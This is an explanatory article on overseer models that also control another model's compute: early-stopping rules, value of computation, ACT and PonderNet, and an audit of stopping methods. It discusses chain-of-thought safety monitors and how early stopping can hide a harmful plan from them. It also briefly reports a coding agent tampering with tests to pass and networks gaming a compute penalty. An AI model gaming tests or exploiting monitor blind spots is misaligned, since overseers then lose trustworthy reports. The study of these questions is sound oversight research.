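# When the model that oversees another also controls its compute

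## What does it mean for one model to judge another and set its compute?

Some AI systems use one model to oversee another. The overseeing model reads what the other has written so far and estimates whether the work is correct or heading towards something harmful. In some designs, it also sets how much more the other model may write before it has to answer. These two powers affect each other, because ending the other model's reasoning early also leaves the overseeing model with less text to judge.

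The *overseer* is the model, or smaller trained component, that judges another model's work. The *overseen model* is the one whose reasoning the overseer judges and whose compute someone has to limit. The *principal* is the people or organisation that deploy both models and whose interests both should serve. An overseer that also sets the overseen model's compute holds the *combined role*.

### Traces, budgets and verifiers

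The overseen model is usually a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) describes how the model first writes a reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, closes it with a special marker, and then writes its response. Traces vary a great deal in length, and every token (word piece) adds time and expense. In *SOMA*, Qian, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran the open model Qwen3-8B on several sets of problems. It generated about 2,300 tokens per question on grade-school arithmetic and about 16,700 on AIME, an American competition for strong school students.

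The operator can cut a trace short after any number of tokens, insert the closing marker and ask for the answer. Early stopping is possible because the model will usually give a provisional answer at that point, whether good or bad.

A token budget is the amount of text a model may generate before it must answer. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory budget, a countdown that shows the company's Claude models how many tokens remain for a task. Claude can overrun it, but a separate setting cuts off the output at a hard limit. Claude may also decline a task or stop early with a partial result if the advisory budget is clearly too small. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a stricter limit, an enforced spending cap on a whole agent session that applies regardless of the quality of the work.

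That opinion comes from a verifier, a model or program that estimates whether an answer or a reasoning step is correct. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) divides trained verifiers by what they score. An outcome reward model gives one score to a complete response. A process reward model scores each step separately, so it can score reasoning that is still in progress. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two kinds of score. Outcome scores are easy to collect where somebody can check final answers, but they do not show which step went wrong. Step scores carry more information, but they are harder to collect and easier for a model to game if their designers specify them badly.

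Step scores are often assigned without anyone checking the logic of each step. In a recipe that *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes, a model completes the same unfinished trace several times, and the step's score is the fraction of completions that reach the known right answer. If six of eight succeed, the score is 0.75. A process reward model trained on such labels estimates what *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) defines as the success probability, the chance that the model arrives at a correct answer if it continues from this point. The score can therefore be high for a clumsy step if the model easily recovers from it, or low for a sound step towards a proof that the model cannot finish.

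### Judging is one job and budgeting another

A model judges another model's reasoning trace by estimating something about it, and budgets that model's compute by choosing whether to let the reasoning continue, stop it, branch into further attempts, or switch the task to a stronger or weaker model. Qian and colleagues take this distinction between judging and budgeting from psychology, where research on metacognition (people's awareness of their own thinking) separates monitoring from control.

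Most verifiers look for errors, while a safety monitor looks for misconduct. A trace can contain misconduct without errors, as when a coding agent passes every test because it has tampered with the tests. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that a language model caught this kind of tampering by reading other models' chains of thought. OpenAI's later *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour from what it can observe. The property may be a form of misbehaviour or something innocent, such as whether the model relied on a hint. The monitor in that work only makes predictions and does not decide how long the other model thinks, so the results apply to judging but not to setting compute.

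Budgeting can mean choosing which model runs or how many attempts it gets, as well as stopping it. In *TRIM* (2026), a cheap model writes a solution step by step, and a routing policy uses step scores to decide whether to keep each step or have an expensive model rewrite it. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) uses a process reward model to set how many separate attempts each problem gets. This works only if the reward model is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the traces it scores at 0.7 go on to succeed. Switching can also happen before any reasoning starts. In 2025, OpenAI built a router into ChatGPT to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model.

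A model can be good at judging another model's work without being good at setting its compute. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) tested this on an agent that carries out tasks by running shell commands. At certain trigger points, a controller told the agent to continue, investigate, recover or abandon the attempt. When the agent wanted to finish, the controller could send it back to verify its work. One comparison was a placebo that gave random advice in the same proportions as a real controller had in development, which separates the value of the controller's judgement from the effect of interrupting the agent. The controllers raised the agent's costs without improving its success rate. This is direct evidence about an overseer that influences compute, but it concerns task success rather than safety.

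### Four ways to place the two jobs

Each job can sit inside the overseen model or outside it, which makes four cases.

| | The overseen model sets its own compute | Something outside sets the compute |
|---|---|---|
| **The overseen model judges its own work** | The model decides for itself how long to think | A cap, or a stopping rule that reads the model's own confidence |
| **Something outside judges the work** | A monitor reports or gives reminders, and the model carries on as it sees fit | An overseer's verdict can end the reasoning |

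Ordinary commercial use often falls in the first cell. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude decides whether and how much to think on each request, and the user's effort setting acts as soft guidance. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to open every response with a token that commits it to no reasoning, brief reasoning or long reasoning, with no second model involved.

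In many early-stopping methods, the model judges its own reasoning and an external rule determines whether it stops. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) has the model assess whether its reasoning so far is enough to answer. If it isn't, the model resumes reasoning and checks again after a set number of tokens. This self-assessment is a weakness, because the paper cites earlier findings that reasoning models are overconfident, especially when they are wrong, and become more so as they reason for longer. That is one reason to use an outside judge.

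An outside judge can work without controlling compute. Qian and colleagues use Jev, a fast decision model that returns a probability instead of text, to watch a reasoning model for pointless rechecking. When Jev first finds it, the system inserts a reminder into the trace that the model may be repeating itself. The reasoning model can ignore this reminder. If the rechecking continues, the system ends the thinking and makes the model answer, which moves the design from the third case to the fourth.

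The fourth case includes the combined role, but it also covers setups where different overseers outside the overseen model hold the two jobs, as when a safety team runs a monitor and the finance department sets a fixed cap. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives both jobs to one controller, which reads the trace at paragraph breaks and chooses one of four actions: continue, reason more concisely, skip to the necessary steps, or stop and conclude. On one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, it raised average accuracy by 4.7 percentage points and cut the generated text by 53.3%. In the adaptive policies of *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), Jev reads the unfinished trace every 500 tokens and also supplies the final answer when the stopping rule is met. The study tested this by replaying stored traces, so it did not interrupt a live reasoning model.

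These experiments concern the combined role directly, but their tasks are questions and problems with known answers, with no harmful plan for the overseer to find. Qian and colleagues suggest that the same kind of monitor could watch for a model starting to comply with a jailbreak (a request designed to get round its safety training), but they evaluate only two uses, overthinking and unanswerable questions.

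It is sometimes unclear whether a component is inside or outside the model it judges. Some methods attach a small component to the reasoning model and leave the model's own weights unchanged. Such a component counts here as an overseer because its designers train it separately to judge what the larger model is doing.

### The stopping loop

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is a survey that includes its own tests. It reduces the many published methods to one loop with four parts, which runs while the model writes.

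1. A checkpoint function looks at the task and the trace so far and returns 0 or 1. On 0, the model simply writes on.
2. On 1, a verifier examines the trace and produces an output: a confidence score, a tentative answer, a measure of how repetitive the text has become, or some other sign that the reasoning suffices.
3. A stopping rule turns that output into a decision to stop or continue.
4. If the decision is to stop, a stopping intervention, usually the marker that ends the thinking phase, goes onto the end of the trace. The model then writes its final answer from whatever reasoning it has.

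If the rule never fires, the model finishes reasoning and answers as usual. The survey covers only stopping within a single reasoning model, but the loop works equally well with a second model as the verifier. In Qian and colleagues' system, the checkpoint comes at the first line break after every 256 tokens. Jev then estimates the probability that the model has already reached an answer and is still rechecking it without naming a specific concern. The rule adds up the evidence over successive checks, so one high estimate has little effect, and after the reminder it fires only when the total reaches a threshold. The intervention then ends the thinking and prompts the model for a final answer.

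The verifier makes the judgement, while the stopping rule and the intervention control compute. The checkpoint function also has some control over compute, because it determines when the verifier runs. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) keeps these parts clearly separate. In its system, PUMA, a detector flags places where the reasoning has become redundant, and a separate check tests whether the model's trial answer is stable and confident enough to stop. The detector's flag alone doesn't stop the reasoning, although a fallback with a weaker test can end a trace that keeps repeating itself.

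An overseer is easier to inspect when its judgment can be separated from its decision about compute. Qian and colleagues choose their threshold before deployment by counting how many practice tasks the intervention turns from right to wrong. A principal who uses this design can read Jev's probability and the threshold separately, and can change the threshold without changing Jev. Wen and colleagues' controller outputs an action, having learned from the results of whole runs which action to choose. It provides no separate score that would show whether it stopped a trace because the work looked finished or because more work looked not worth the compute.

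Nguyen and colleagues, whose audit of ten methods found none that wins consistently, set three requirements for a clean stop: the answer must be correct, the model must use less compute in total than full reasoning would, and it must actually stop reasoning rather than continue inside its answer. A *premature stop* fails the first requirement because it locks in a wrong answer that further reasoning would have corrected. For an overseer with safety duties, a stop must also count as premature if it hides a problem that further reasoning would have revealed. Such a stop can still meet all three requirements.

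### A coding agent with 1,000 tasks

Later calculations will use a simple example. Suppose a company runs a coding agent on 1,000 tasks, each of which takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and costs 10 units. Each task independently has a 2% chance of containing a harmful plan, which shows only in the second half of the trace, where the overseer could prevent it. The overseer may also stop any task at the halfway mark, which saves 5 units. These figures are invented, and the 2% is not an estimate of how often real agents misbehave.

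### Why designers join the two jobs

Designers build an overseer that controls compute, even though it can save 5 units by not checking, because the signal it uses to judge progress also helps decide whether more compute is worth using. Wen and colleagues state that further computation is worthwhile only while its expected benefit outweighs the resources it uses. Applying this principle requires an estimate of the benefit, and a verifier that forecasts success already provides most of what is needed for one.

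*Re-FORC* (Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small forecaster to a reasoning model. Given a question and a partial trace, the forecaster predicts the expected reward after different amounts of further thinking, and the system can then continue, stop or switch to another model. Suppose it forecasts a 60% chance of a correct answer now and 62% after another 4,000 tokens. This forecast is a judgment of how the work is going, and the system can also use it to decide whether to continue, given the price of 4,000 tokens and the value of a correct answer. Stopping this way used up to 26% less compute than fixed cut-offs at the same accuracy.

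A separate budgeting system would need the same forecast. It could use the judge's forecast or spend more compute reading the trace again. Combining the two jobs avoids this duplication, which is a good argument for doing so when the goal is correctness. The argument applies to safety only if the forecast also covers safety. A forecaster trained on correct answers could predict no further gain halfway through one of the coding agent's tasks, before the harmful plan appears.

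## How does a learned stopping rule weigh another step against its cost?

The forecaster that Zabounidis and colleagues built applies an old principle from decision theory that a system should keep computing as long as the next step is worth more than it costs. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the net benefit of a step, called the *value of computation*, as the expected improvement in the decision if that step is followed by the best possible continuation, minus the cost of all that computing. The system should stop and act when no computation has a positive value.

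The coding agent costs 1 unit per 1,000 tokens. Suppose a correct result is worth 100 units to the company. If another 1,000 tokens would raise the chance of a correct result from 70% to 75%, they would add 5 units of expected value at a cost of 1, so the agent should continue. If the next 1,000 tokens would raise the chance by only half a percentage point, they would add half a unit, which is less than they cost, so the agent should stop.

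*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when Matheson and I. J. Good proposed it independently, Good as a way to control search in chess. Russell and Wefald developed it into a theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning, in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1989) and other papers from around the same time. *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2002) explains the theory with the example of a chief executive who can make an unpopular decision now or first spend a week on a simulation. The simulation's net value is the benefit of acting on its results instead of acting now, minus the loss from the week's delay.

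Calculating this exactly is usually infeasible. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that choosing the best sequence of computations is harder than the original problem, so a perfect stopping rule could easily use more compute than it saves. Russell and Wefald instead rated each computation as if it were the last one before acting. According to Hay and colleagues, this shortcut tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation. Suppose a check takes 2,000 tokens and would add 10 percentage points, but half a check shows nothing. The shortcut counts no gain from the first 1,000 tokens and stops, although the whole check would have gained 10 units and used 2. Hay and colleagues also prove that whenever the shortcut continues, the optimal rule would too, so the shortcut's only mistakes are stopping too early.

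### Adaptive Computation Time and PonderNet

Neural networks learned stopping rules of this kind years before reasoning models existed. A recurrent network reads its input piece by piece and normally updates its internal state once per piece. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let the network repeat the update a variable number of times for each piece. After each update, an extra output called the halting unit gives a value between 0 and 1. The network adds up these values and stops repeating the update once the total reaches 0.99.

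Suppose the halting values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. Their total is 0.4 after two updates, so the network continues, and 1.1 after the third, so it stops at N = 3 steps. Its output is an average of the three steps' outputs, with weights that add up to 1. The first two steps use their halting values as weights, and the last step gets the *remainder*, R = 1 − (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.6. The *ponder cost* is N + R, here 3.6. Training minimises the prediction error plus τ times the ponder cost, where τ (tau) is a time penalty that the designer chooses. If τ is 0.01, these three steps add 0.036 to the quantity that training minimises.

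The ponder cost includes the remainder R because N changes in jumps, and training by small adjustments needs a quantity that changes smoothly. If the first halting value rises from 0.1 to 0.2, R falls to 0.5 and the ponder cost to 3.5. Once the first two values add up to 0.99, the model no longer takes the third step. Raising an early halting value also moves weight from the last step to an earlier one, which may make the prediction worse. Under Graves's equations, training raises the halting value only if the added error per unit of weight moved is smaller than τ, so the last step must improve the prediction enough to justify its computation, as the value of computation requires.

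Graves tested this on parity, which asks whether a string of up to 64 numbers contains an odd number of ones. Networks limited to one update got almost 40% of cases wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With adaptive computation and a τ of 0.03 or less, the average error fell below 5%. But the results depended heavily on τ, and Graves had no principled way of choosing it.

He also found that networks could get around a slightly different penalty, on the expected number of steps. They gave the first step a halting value just below the threshold, kept the following values at zero, and halted much later. This put nearly all the weight on the first step, so the penalty was about that of a single step. But the networks made the last step's output so large that it dominated the average anyway, so they still benefited from the extra steps.

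*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) changed the meaning of the halting values. Each value is now the probability that the network stops at that step if it has not stopped already. With values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 for the first three steps, the chance of stopping at step two is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and at step three it is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441. The probability that the network continues past step three is 0.189.

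| Step | Halting value | Running total | Weight in Adaptive Computation Time | Chance that PonderNet stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.441 |

PonderNet fixed several faults in Graves's method. That method could adjust the amount of computing only through the last step's remainder, which biased the training signal, while PonderNet can calculate the expected number of steps exactly. PonderNet answers with the output of the step where it stops. During training it averages the steps' errors instead of their outputs, so the network no longer gains from an oversized late output. Instead of setting τ, the designer states roughly how many steps to expect, and training penalises the network for departing from that expectation.

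On parity, a network that initially expected to take ten steps ended up taking about three, and training failed only when the designer expected about one. When Banino and colleagues trained networks on shorter strings and tested them on longer ones, PonderNet was almost perfect and Adaptive Computation Time did no better than chance. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov, 2017) had already treated halting values as conditional probabilities in image recognition.

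Both methods are now mainly of historical interest. Their steps were internal updates in small networks and produced no text for an overseer to read. The same trade-off applies to language models, and *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) addresses it under its old name.

### A price for each token

In a reasoning model, a step is a stretch of text, and the stopping rule penalises each token. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) trains a small stopping policy to maximise A − λL, where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the number of tokens so far, and λ (lambda) is the penalty per token. If λ is 0.00001, another 1,000 tokens are worth generating only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by at least one percentage point. If λ is 0.0001, the threshold is ten percentage points. The method shortened reasoning by 20% to 60% with little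 loss of accuracy.

Many other methods stop once confidence passes a fixed threshold. Ehab and colleagues prove that even the best threshold can do arbitrarily worse than the optimal rule. For example, two traces might each have a 50% chance of being right, but another 2,000 tokens would raise one to 90% and the other to only 51%. At the lower token penalty, those tokens are worth using only if they add more than two percentage points, so the optimal rule continues the first trace and stops the second. A threshold treats both traces the same way because their current confidence is equal.

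Re-FORC, the forecaster of Zabounidis and colleagues, can tell such traces apart. To train it, they cut finished traces at regular intervals, asked the reasoning model for an answer at each cut, and recorded how often it was right. Its forecasts reach up to 8,192 tokens ahead, in steps of 512. The system continues if, for some number of further tokens t,

forecast(t) × (1 − best reward so far) > λ × t.

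In the previous section's example, the forecast was 60% now and 62% after another 4,000 tokens. The left side is then 0.62 × 0.4, or about 0.25, which is much more than the two-point rise. It is so much larger because the formula assumes that the system can discard a new answer if it is worse and keep the old one. That assumption makes sense for separate attempts if there is a way to tell which answer is better. On a single trace with no such check, the real gain is closer to two points. At a λ of 0.00001, the penalty for the extra tokens is four points, so the system would continue under the formula, although it would stop if it compared the two-point gain directly with the penalty.

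When Zabounidis and colleagues set a high penalty on compute, the hardest problems received a smaller share of the tokens than they did without early stopping. The forecaster was also sometimes overconfident, which led to wasted sampling in their tests. Their system and that of Ehab and colleagues provide direct evidence about models that both oversee another model and control its compute, but they were tested only on mathematics problems.

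The gain from further tokens also varies with the problem's difficulty. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), accuracy on easy problems peaked at about 1,500 tokens, while hard problems benefited from up to about 8,000. Beyond 12,000 tokens, more reasoning lowered average accuracy, so a good rule would have stopped there even if tokens were free.

A company that runs many tasks usually has a limit on total spending, and has to work out how heavily to penalise each unit of compute to stay within it. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a Lagrange multiplier, which turns a limit on a total into a penalty per unit. In the paper's experiments, the unit is one sampled answer, and the model's final answer is the one that most samples agree on. Each question gets the number of samples that maximises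 its accuracy minus the total penalty for those samples.

Suppose three questions share a limit of six samples, and each can get either one or four. Three more samples would raise the chance of a correct answer from 95% to 96% on an easy question, from 40% to 70% on a moderately hard one, and from 5% to 6% on a nearly hopeless one. If the rule subtracts a penalty of five percentage points per sample, the three extra samples must add more than 15 points to be worthwhile. Only the moderately hard question gains that much, so it gets four samples and the others get one each, for a total of six. With a penalty of 0.2 points per sample, all three questions would get four, for a total of twelve. Zhai and colleagues prove that total compute use never rises as the penalty increases, so a simple search can find the penalty that fits the limit.

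This calculation requires knowing in advance how accuracy on each question would change with more samples. For new questions, Zhai and colleagues train a classifier to predict the right number of samples from features that take little compute to obtain, such as the question's length and the model's uncertainty on one quick pass. With an average of two samples per question, DeepSeek-V3 answered 56.2% of a set of competition problems correctly, compared with 51.7% when every question got exactly two. The classifier never judges a reasoning trace, so this result is evidence only about budgeting.

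With a shared budget, how much an overseer in the combined role sees of one task would depend on how difficult the others are. If many other tasks suddenly benefit from more compute, each further step on any task needs a larger expected benefit to justify it, so the overseer stops some traces earlier although nothing about them has changed.

### Halting inside the reasoning model

Some researchers train the reasoning model itself to decide when to stop. Their setups have no separate overseer, so their results concern only how a model learns to set its own compute.

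Kassenaar and colleagues trained a small model that begins by choosing no reasoning, brief reasoning or long reasoning, with a reward that takes response length into account. A correct answer earns up to 1.3 in the no-reasoning mode, up to 1.2 in the brief mode, and always 1.0 in the long mode. The two higher rewards shrink as the response gets longer, so a correct answer earns the most in the no-reasoning mode below about 800 tokens and in the long mode above about 3,000. The no-reasoning and brief modes also have length limits, beyond which any answer counts as wrong. On a standard set of 500 competition problems, the trained model's responses averaged 2,811 tokens instead of 4,796, and its accuracy was 0.782 instead of 0.796.

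An earlier version with two modes failed on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Correct solutions were short, and using more tokens did not turn failed attempts into correct ones. Because long reasoning brought no extra reward, the model came to use one mode for everything. A model can learn to reserve long reasoning for the problems that need it only if training includes such problems and the reward reflects the benefit.

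*Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) trains a model to stop once its own answer has stopped changing. To find that point, the researchers ask the model for an answer at up to 40 points in a finished reasoning trace. In one example, the model reaches 107, changes to 106, and later returns to 107. The answer is already correct at 1,235 tokens but is stable only from 1,573, so training teaches the model to stop from that point on. On one 4-billion-parameter model, this cut the average length by 40%, from 4,829 tokens to 2,904, and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point.

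An answer that is wrong and never changes also counts as stable. Brown and colleagues consider stopping desirable there too, because the remaining text uses tokens without correcting the answer. That is reasonable if only the answer matters, but the remaining text, which the training labels mark as waste, might still have contained useful information for a safety monitor.

Ideal stopping could raise accuracy as well as save tokens. Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 0.664 on their development problems when it ran to its usual end. Stopping each trace at the best moment would have raised this to 0.823. Continuing past that moment turned a correct answer wrong on 21.0% of problems and corrected a wrong one on only 5.1%, a difference that accounts for the whole gap. Nguyen and colleagues also report that further reasoning can spoil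 a correct answer. But the 0.823 score relies on hindsight, and Jayabahu and Adeleke's measures of when the model "knows" depend on the correct answer, which a deployed system does not have.

Their practical method captures much less of this gain. They compared the model's internal activity before and after it settled on an answer and found a direction, the halt vector, that makes the model finish sooner when they strengthen it. They then trained the model on 24 problems to produce this change by itself. On five other sets of problems, the trained model used 20% to 24% fewer thinking tokens, and its accuracy stayed within about three percentage points of the original. When Brown and colleagues adapted the method to their 4-billion-parameter model, it saved only about 14%.

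Jayabahu and Adeleke also tried rewarding shorter correct answers. On one set of competition problems, an ordinary length penalty cut thinking by 5.9%, and the best of their more elaborate per-problem budgets cut it by 4.5%. They blame the form of the reward, since one number for a 5,000-token trace can't indicate where the model should have stopped. Brown and colleagues avoid this problem by labeling many points along each trace.

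### What the objective leaves out

Schut and Wooldridge's account of the value of computation works with any measure of how desirable an outcome is, so a principal could count avoided harm as part of the gain. The systems described here use narrower measures. The early networks reduced prediction error, and the systems for language models reward correct answers or, in Brown and colleagues' case, answers that have stopped changing, so safety affects the decision to stop only if someone adds it to the objective.

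Making a stopping rule account for harm may take more than a new score. Zabounidis and colleagues' reward depends on the question and the final answer, so replacing the mathematics grade with a safety score would still miss harm that appeared only in the reasoning. They say their method does not address the safety of the underlying models, and warn that a badly calibrated forecaster could cut off reasoning on important queries. The training data can leave out harm too. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) used examples from successful runs, and acknowledges that these may not cover the situations an agent meets once early stopping changes its actions.

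A better forecaster would not solve this. Hay and colleagues prove that even the optimal rule performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. The value of perfect information is what the decision-maker would gain by learning the truth outright. If an answer is already 95% likely to be correct, certainty can add at most five percentage points. If the objective deducts one point per 1,000 tokens, the optimal rule generates at most 5,000 more tokens on average. A harmful plan later in the trace does not raise that limit, however serious it is, unless the objective penalizes harm.

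## Can an overseer tell when another model has reasoned enough?

To decide when to stop a reasoning trace, an overseer has to compare two probabilities. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) calls them the commitment and the verdict. The *commitment* is the chance that the model's answer would be correct if it stopped now. The *verdict* is the chance that its final answer will be correct if it keeps reasoning. Stopping raises accuracy only when the commitment is higher than the verdict.

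Suppose traces A and B both have a verdict of 0.8. In trace A, the model has set up the problem but not finished the calculation, so its commitment is 0.4. In trace B, the model has probably found the right answer but may still abandon it, so its commitment is 0.9. Stopping trace A lowers the chance of a correct answer by 40 percentage points, while stopping trace B raises it by 10. An overseer that forecasts 0.8 for both traces is right about both, but its forecasts give it no reason to stop B rather than A.

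A penalty on tokens slightly lowers the commitment at which a trace should stop. At 0.00001 per token, 2,000 remaining tokens add up to a penalty of 0.02, so a trace with a verdict of 0.8 should stop once its commitment passes 0.78, even though stopping there slightly lowers accuracy.

Many process reward models learn to predict only whether the reasoning will eventually succeed. Re-FORC comes closer to what a stopping rule needs, because it predicts the reward both for stopping immediately and for thinking further.

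Watching how the verdict changes doesn't solve the problem. An accurate forecast already accounts for what is likely to happen next, so on average its next value equals its present one (such a sequence is called a martingale). If a verdict of 0.8 could move to either 0.7 or 0.9, and the fall were more likely, the verdict should already be below 0.8. The verdict therefore stays level on average whether further reasoning is improving the current answer or spoiling it.

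Zhou and colleagues showed that a model's chance of being right if it answers now can be far lower than its chance if it keeps reasoning. They took 90 points where a small reasoning model had a correct answer and inserted a false note into the trace, in which the model seemed to notice an error and switch to a wrong answer. When they made the model answer immediately, it was right in only 32.2% of cases. When they let it continue, it was right in 93.6%, almost the same as the 94.4% without the note. Stopping just after the note would therefore have lowered accuracy by about 60 points.

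Without such interference, the model seldom lost a correct answer by continuing to reason. Zhou and colleagues found 379 places where the model had a correct answer and generated four new continuations from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and at 348 of the places all four continuations kept the right answer. A hindsight rule that was given the answers and stopped each trace at its best checkpoint raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points on this model and 2.5 on a larger one, though it saved 39% of the tokens. In Jayabahu and Adeleke's study, the gain with hindsight was about 16 percentage points, so the possible improvement in accuracy varies a lot between models and sets of problems.

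Some graphs also make long reasoning look more harmful than it is. Researchers often plot accuracy among the traces that are still running at each length. Suppose four traces are running and three have the right answer, so accuracy is 75%. If two of the correct ones finish, accuracy among the rest is 50%, although no answer has changed. On the small model, accuracy among running traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Accuracy in the traces that kept running rose by 8.5 points, but mostly correct traces finished and dropped out of the average, which lowered it by 16.8 points. A designer who used the falling curve to set a token cap would cut off hard problems that were still benefiting from more reasoning.

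### What a stopping rule can read

Nobody can observe the commitment or the verdict directly, so stopping rules rely on signals that may track them.

A small classifier can learn to read a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally for each token, without generating any extra text. In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) train one to detect whether a reasoning model has already reached the answer it will finish with. Like a halting unit, the classifier gives an output at every step, but they add it to a model that is already trained and leave that model unchanged. To make the training labels, they use another reasoning model to find where each trace first reaches its final answer, and label every token from there on as a place to stop. In use, the reasoning ends when most of the classifier's last ten predictions are to stop. The classifier is trained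 to detect the model's own final answer, right or wrong, so a perfect version would save tokens with little effect on accuracy.

*Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduced DEER, which uses a model's confidence in a trial answer to decide when to end its reasoning. When the model writes a word such as "Wait", which often marks a change of approach, the system asks it for a trial answer. It then averages the probabilities of the most likely token at each position in that answer. If these are 0.99, 0.97 and 0.92, the average is 0.96, and a threshold of 0.95 would end the reasoning there. If the average is below the threshold, the system discards the trial answer and the model continues reasoning. On four DeepSeek models, DEER shortened reasoning by 30% to 43% and raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points.

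Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If only two tokens are possible and they are equally likely, the entropy is about 0.69 nats (a unit of information). If one has a 97% chance and the other 3%, it is about 0.13. EntroCut treats low entropy at a turning point in the reasoning as a sign that the model is ready to answer.

Other methods, such as Dynasor and Answer Convergence, prompt the model for trial answers at regular intervals and stop the reasoning once enough of them agree. The trial answers also use tokens, and a complete answer to a coding task can take thousands.

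A separate judging model needs only the text of the trace, so it also works with commercial models whose internals are closed. Both a judging model and a trained classifier such as TERMINATOR are overseers in the full sense. Confidence, entropy and repeated answers come from the overseen model itself, so experiments with them show how well an outside rule can set compute, but not how well an outside judge can.

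### An audit of ten methods

In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared ten methods on five open reasoning models and eight benchmarks covering maths and science, coding, and factual accuracy. They recorded the models' full traces and replayed them, so every method worked from the same reasoning. Their compute figures count every token the model generated for its reasoning, its final answer, and any trial answers or other checks. They left out the compute needed to reread the trace because they assumed the system stores and reuses its earlier processing.

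They compared the methods with a hindsight oracle that had access to the right answers. For each question, it chose the smallest of twelve budgets, from 512 to 32,768 tokens, at which the model answered correctly. On maths and science, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b scored 82.4% with full reasoning and 89.4% with the oracle. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the oracle gives the model up to twelve chances at each question and counts any success. Luck should add most where guessing is easy, as on the yes-or-no questions in one of the factual benchmarks.

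Nguyen and colleagues also scored each method's efficiency against the oracle's. They divided the number of tokens the oracle needs by the number the method needs, at accuracy levels ranging from what the model achieves with no reasoning to what the oracle achieves. If the oracle needs up to 1,000 tokens per question to reach some level and the method needs up to 4,000, the method scores 0.25 for that level. It scores zero for any level it never reaches, and its final score is the average across levels. The highest score in the audit was 0.468, for a method called Thought Calibration on coding with the model Gemma 4 E4B. On maths and science with Qwen3.5-4B, the same method cut accuracy from 80.2% to 30.8%.

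| Accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B | Maths and science | Coding | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight oracle | 86.5% | 51.8% | 68.3% |
| Full reasoning | 80.2% | 42.4% | 56.9% |
| Statistical Early Exit | 80.2% | 42.6% | 57.3% |
| EntroCut | 70.0% | 32.3% | 45.9% |
| DEER | 68.6% | 37.0% | 46.5% |
| TERMINATOR | 57.2% | 37.4% | 53.1% |
| Thought Calibration | 30.8% | 32.3% | 49.2% |
| No reasoning | 46.9% | 25.4% | 52.4% |

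Statistical Early Exit, which uses signs of uncertainty to decide when to stop, generally kept its accuracy by cutting few tokens. On the factual questions, answering without reasoning used fewer tokens than DEER and EntroCut and got more answers right. Results also varied by model. On coding, DEER lost more than five points with Qwen3.5-4B but gained almost two with gpt-oss-20b, and four methods each had the best efficiency score on at least one of the five models.

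Most of the methods failed most often by stopping too early. Stopping late also had risks. Once a model had given a correct answer, attempts from later points failed between less than 1% and more than 20% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. These reversals did not always appear in the visible text. In a small sample of traces that kept switching between right and wrong, 23 of 56 reversals changed the answer the model gave when stopped but not the candidate answer it had written in the trace.

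Stopping a model early can also weaken the reasoning behind a correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues had another model score how well the remaining reasoning supported each answer. Among correct answers, early stopping lowered the average score in 63 of 64 comparisons with full reasoning. Accuracy and token counts do not measure this loss, but an overseer that has to explain or check a result would have less supporting reasoning to use. In some cases, early stopping also failed to end the reasoning. With Qwen3.5-4B, almost half of the early stops led to answers containing words such as "wait" or other signs that the model was still reasoning.

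### Why TERMINATOR's results differ

The *Terminator* project page (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) reports much better figures than the audit. With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, TERMINATOR cut the average length from 5,037 tokens to 2,425, while accuracy fell only from 91.1% to 90.7%. Accuracy fell more on harder material, from 74.4% to 69.4% on a set of AIME problems and from 57.6% to 52.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On a coding test with the larger Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 83.3%.

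In the audit, TERMINATOR was among the weakest methods. With R1-Qwen3-8B, accuracy on maths and science fell from 76.6% to 28.6%, barely above the 26.9% that the model scored without reasoning.

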